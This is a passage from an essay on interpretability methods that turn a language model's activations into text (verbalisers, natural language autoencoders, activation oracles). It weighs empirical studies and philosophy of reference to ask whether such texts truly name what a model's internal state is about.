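This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers started both models off on summaries written by Claude and penalised the first model for drifting from that style.

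The texts can mention things that the target has not yet written. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the text for its activation already mentioned a rabbit, and Claude went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. About half the time, the rhyme changed as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house". So the text reflected something that affects what Claude writes, though "rabbit" here is a rhyme word and not a name for any particular rabbit.

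### The right theme and the wrong name

The autoencoders are least reliable about specifics, which matter most for naming a referent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme, such as that it concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about specific people or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder produced the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. We would expect this pattern if the activation, or the verbaliser's decoding of it, specified the kind of thing more precisely than the individual.

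Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the output of four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Depending on the model, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. One source said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The autoencoder's text correctly said that the passage gave someone's real name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two look like garbled versions of "Grizzell", so a trace of the name may have survived.

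An unsupported claim may still be true of the activation, because the target may have inferred something that the text doesn't state. But that is hard to argue when one man is given three different real names. It is also unclear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about level, but in Lek and colleagues' training runs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

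Despite these errors, the texts contain a lot of information. Using only the autoencoder's text, another language model could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also compared passages that share nearly all their words, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model gave the right answer a higher probability when it had the text for the right passage than when it had the text for the near copy, so the texts must record some details as well as the topic.

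Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that there is no conflict. A good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text can do that without describing the activation truly. In Donnellan's example, a party guest likewise picks out a man who is drinking water by calling him "the man drinking a martini". If the verbaliser always wrote "King Jungjong" for a certain activation, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild it from those words even if the activation had nothing to do with the king.

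Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. That counts against a code in the exact wording, but a wrong king's name would survive translation. Their better evidence is that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The difference was too noisy to check claims one at a time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) requires such checks, because it judges whether each claim is true of the activation, however well the whole text reconstructs it.

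A reader model may also fail to report a concept that other methods can still detect, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) show in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*.

### Did the name come from the state or the reader?

A verbaliser is a language model with its own learned knowledge. If it receives an activation for the Eiffel Tower and outputs "Paris", the activation may have contained the city, or the verbaliser may have identified the tower and supplied the city from what it learned in training.

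Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that common tests could not distinguish these possibilities. The tests asked for facts such as a country's currency. With special training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% when reading its own activations. Without that training, it also averaged 64% when given the original text and the question instead of the activations.

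To separate the two sources, the researchers invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and so on, and taught these facts to the target but not to the reader. The reader got the country right 72% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotypes a name suggests, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, so it had apparently been guessing from the names. When both the people and their attributes were wholly invented, it scored zero on everything.

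That zero may be weaker evidence than it seems, because a reader that has never encountered a made-up word would have trouble producing it, even if it could detect that the target associated something with the person.

The reverse test, in which the researchers taught the facts to the reader but not to the target, is more damaging. An accurate reader should have had nothing to report, but this one gave the "right" answers 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when both models had learned such facts. Guessing would account for some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the reader was clearly giving answers that the target did not have.

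Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with shuffled facts and their more widely trained oracles, which had not been trained on facts about the invented people. The target's input was only "My name is" and a name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, up from about 5% for readers without the training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. At least some of these answers must have come from the activations, because they could not have come from the oracle's memory or the sound of the name. The secret-word results support the same conclusion.

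Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this by doing arithmetic on activations. Their sums followed the pattern

Greece − Athens + Baghdad ≈ Iraq

where each name stands for the activation that the word produces. The verbaliser received only the combined list of numbers. The word that completed the analogy appeared in 80–87% of its texts, and the subtracted word almost never did. The result did not depend on the third word alone. In cases where the activation for "Baghdad", say, never made the verbaliser mention Iraq, the combination still did so 77–82% of the time.

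This is good evidence that the name depends on the state, but it doesn't show that the state was about Iraq. The sum might amount to "country" plus "Baghdad", and a verbaliser that encodes some geography could supply the name "Iraq". Evans's receptionist did something similar when she told a visitor that he wanted to see Mr X. The visitor's aims determined whom she named, even though he had never heard of Mr X.

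*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) holds the candidate names fixed and changes the activation to see whether the ranking of candidates follows the source. This test would expose a reader that ignores the activation, but not one that completes a description from its own knowledge. Detecting the second kind requires varying the reader's knowledge too. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs on which the target and reader would give different answers, and checking whether the target's activations change the reader's answer. Suppose one reader has learned that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and another has learned, falsely, that Blur did. Both receive the same activation from a target that has just processed a text about the band that played its first gig there. If the readers name different bands, the activation probably contained only the description, but if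 both name Oasis, it contained something more.

### Adding a word to the vocabulary

An experimenter can give the original model a new word instead of relying on a second model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers added an embedding for the new word and trained only that embedding. The training examples paired requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", where the new word fills the blank, with answers of a certain style, such as one-sentence answers.

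They then asked the model what the word meant. For a word that stood for incorrect answers, it described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although its training had included no definitions. To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into the request in place of the new word and measured

share of the gap closed = (new score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

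The new words closed an average of 92% of the gap across seven styles. Longer descriptions, which another model, Gemini, wrote by summarising Gemma's answers, closed 83%. For at least one style, Gemini's description may reflect how Gemma answered as well as what it said.

Single-word synonyms were less effective. Gemma's synonym for the one-sentence style was "lack", and asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. That closed about 65% of the gap between its original average and the training answers' average of 1.2 sentences. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, cutting its median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they have the same effect on models but look unrelated to people.

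Gemma's answers did not always reflect what a new word had come to mean. One new word made Gemma use "like" unusually often. Its embedding had started as a copy of the one for "single", and when the researchers asked for synonyms, Gemma produced "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". None of these closed more than 2% of the gap. The synonyms seem to reflect the embedding's starting point rather than the meaning it acquired in training.

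These words all stand for styles of answer or for topics such as islands. Checking a definition by whether it produces the same behaviour makes sense for a style, because an answer that meets the conditions for being short is short. The check would be much weaker for an individual. "The teacher of Alexander" might lead a model to the same answers as "Aristotle" does, but Kripke's arguments suggest that the name "Aristotle" could still refer to the same man if someone else had taught Alexander.

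### Reporting a referent or fixing one

A commuter who has seen the same woman on the train for years may learn that she is called Claire. The commuter could already think about her and now also knows her name. By contrast, someone who draws a line around seven stars and calls them "the Kite" is naming a group that did not exist until they drew the line.

Suppose an engineer takes the face-matching network's unnamed activation for Ana and connects it to the word "Ana" in a language model. The word refers to Ana because people use it for her, so the connection does not show that the activation was already about her. The activation might have stood for faces like hers, or for Ana in indoor light, and come to refer to Ana herself only when the engineer labeled it.

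If the activation already has a referent, "Bea" is the wrong word for it, whatever the engineer intends. But if naming fixes the referent, the engineer's first choice cannot be mistaken, just as it could not be a mistake to include a particular star when first defining the constellation the Kite.

An experimenter can look for signs that a boundary existed before the network learned the word for it. The network has to stay frozen while it learns the word, as Gemma did, because training can also change its representations. This happened when researchers taught vision-language models arbitrary names for squiggles. For example, the experimenter could teach the word "Ana" from ten photographs of Ana at 25, then test the network on photographs of her at 55 and of a young lookalike. If the network applies the word to the older Ana but not to the lookalike, it must already have grouped Ana's pictures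 together, because ten pictures of a young woman could not have taught it how she would age.

As a control, the experimenter teaches the network another word for an arbitrary group made up of half of Ana's pictures and half of the lookalike's. If the network learns this word as easily as "Ana" and extends it as well to the rest of its group, the grouping comes from the labels. A third condition adds a few of the lookalike's pictures to the ten labelled "Ana". If the word still ends up applying only to Ana, that would suggest that the network already had a category that constrained what the label could apply to.

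Success on all of these would be good evidence that the word attached to something already in the network. An internalist could accept that and say that the network represents a very detailed type of face rather than Ana herself. A verbaliser would not settle the matter, because the network trained on photographs of Ana and the one trained on identical photographs of her twin produce the same activations, so it would give the same text for both. If that text were "this is Ana", someone who thinks history fixes reference would say that it was true of one network and false of the other. To find out which, they would have to check whose photographs each network was trained on.
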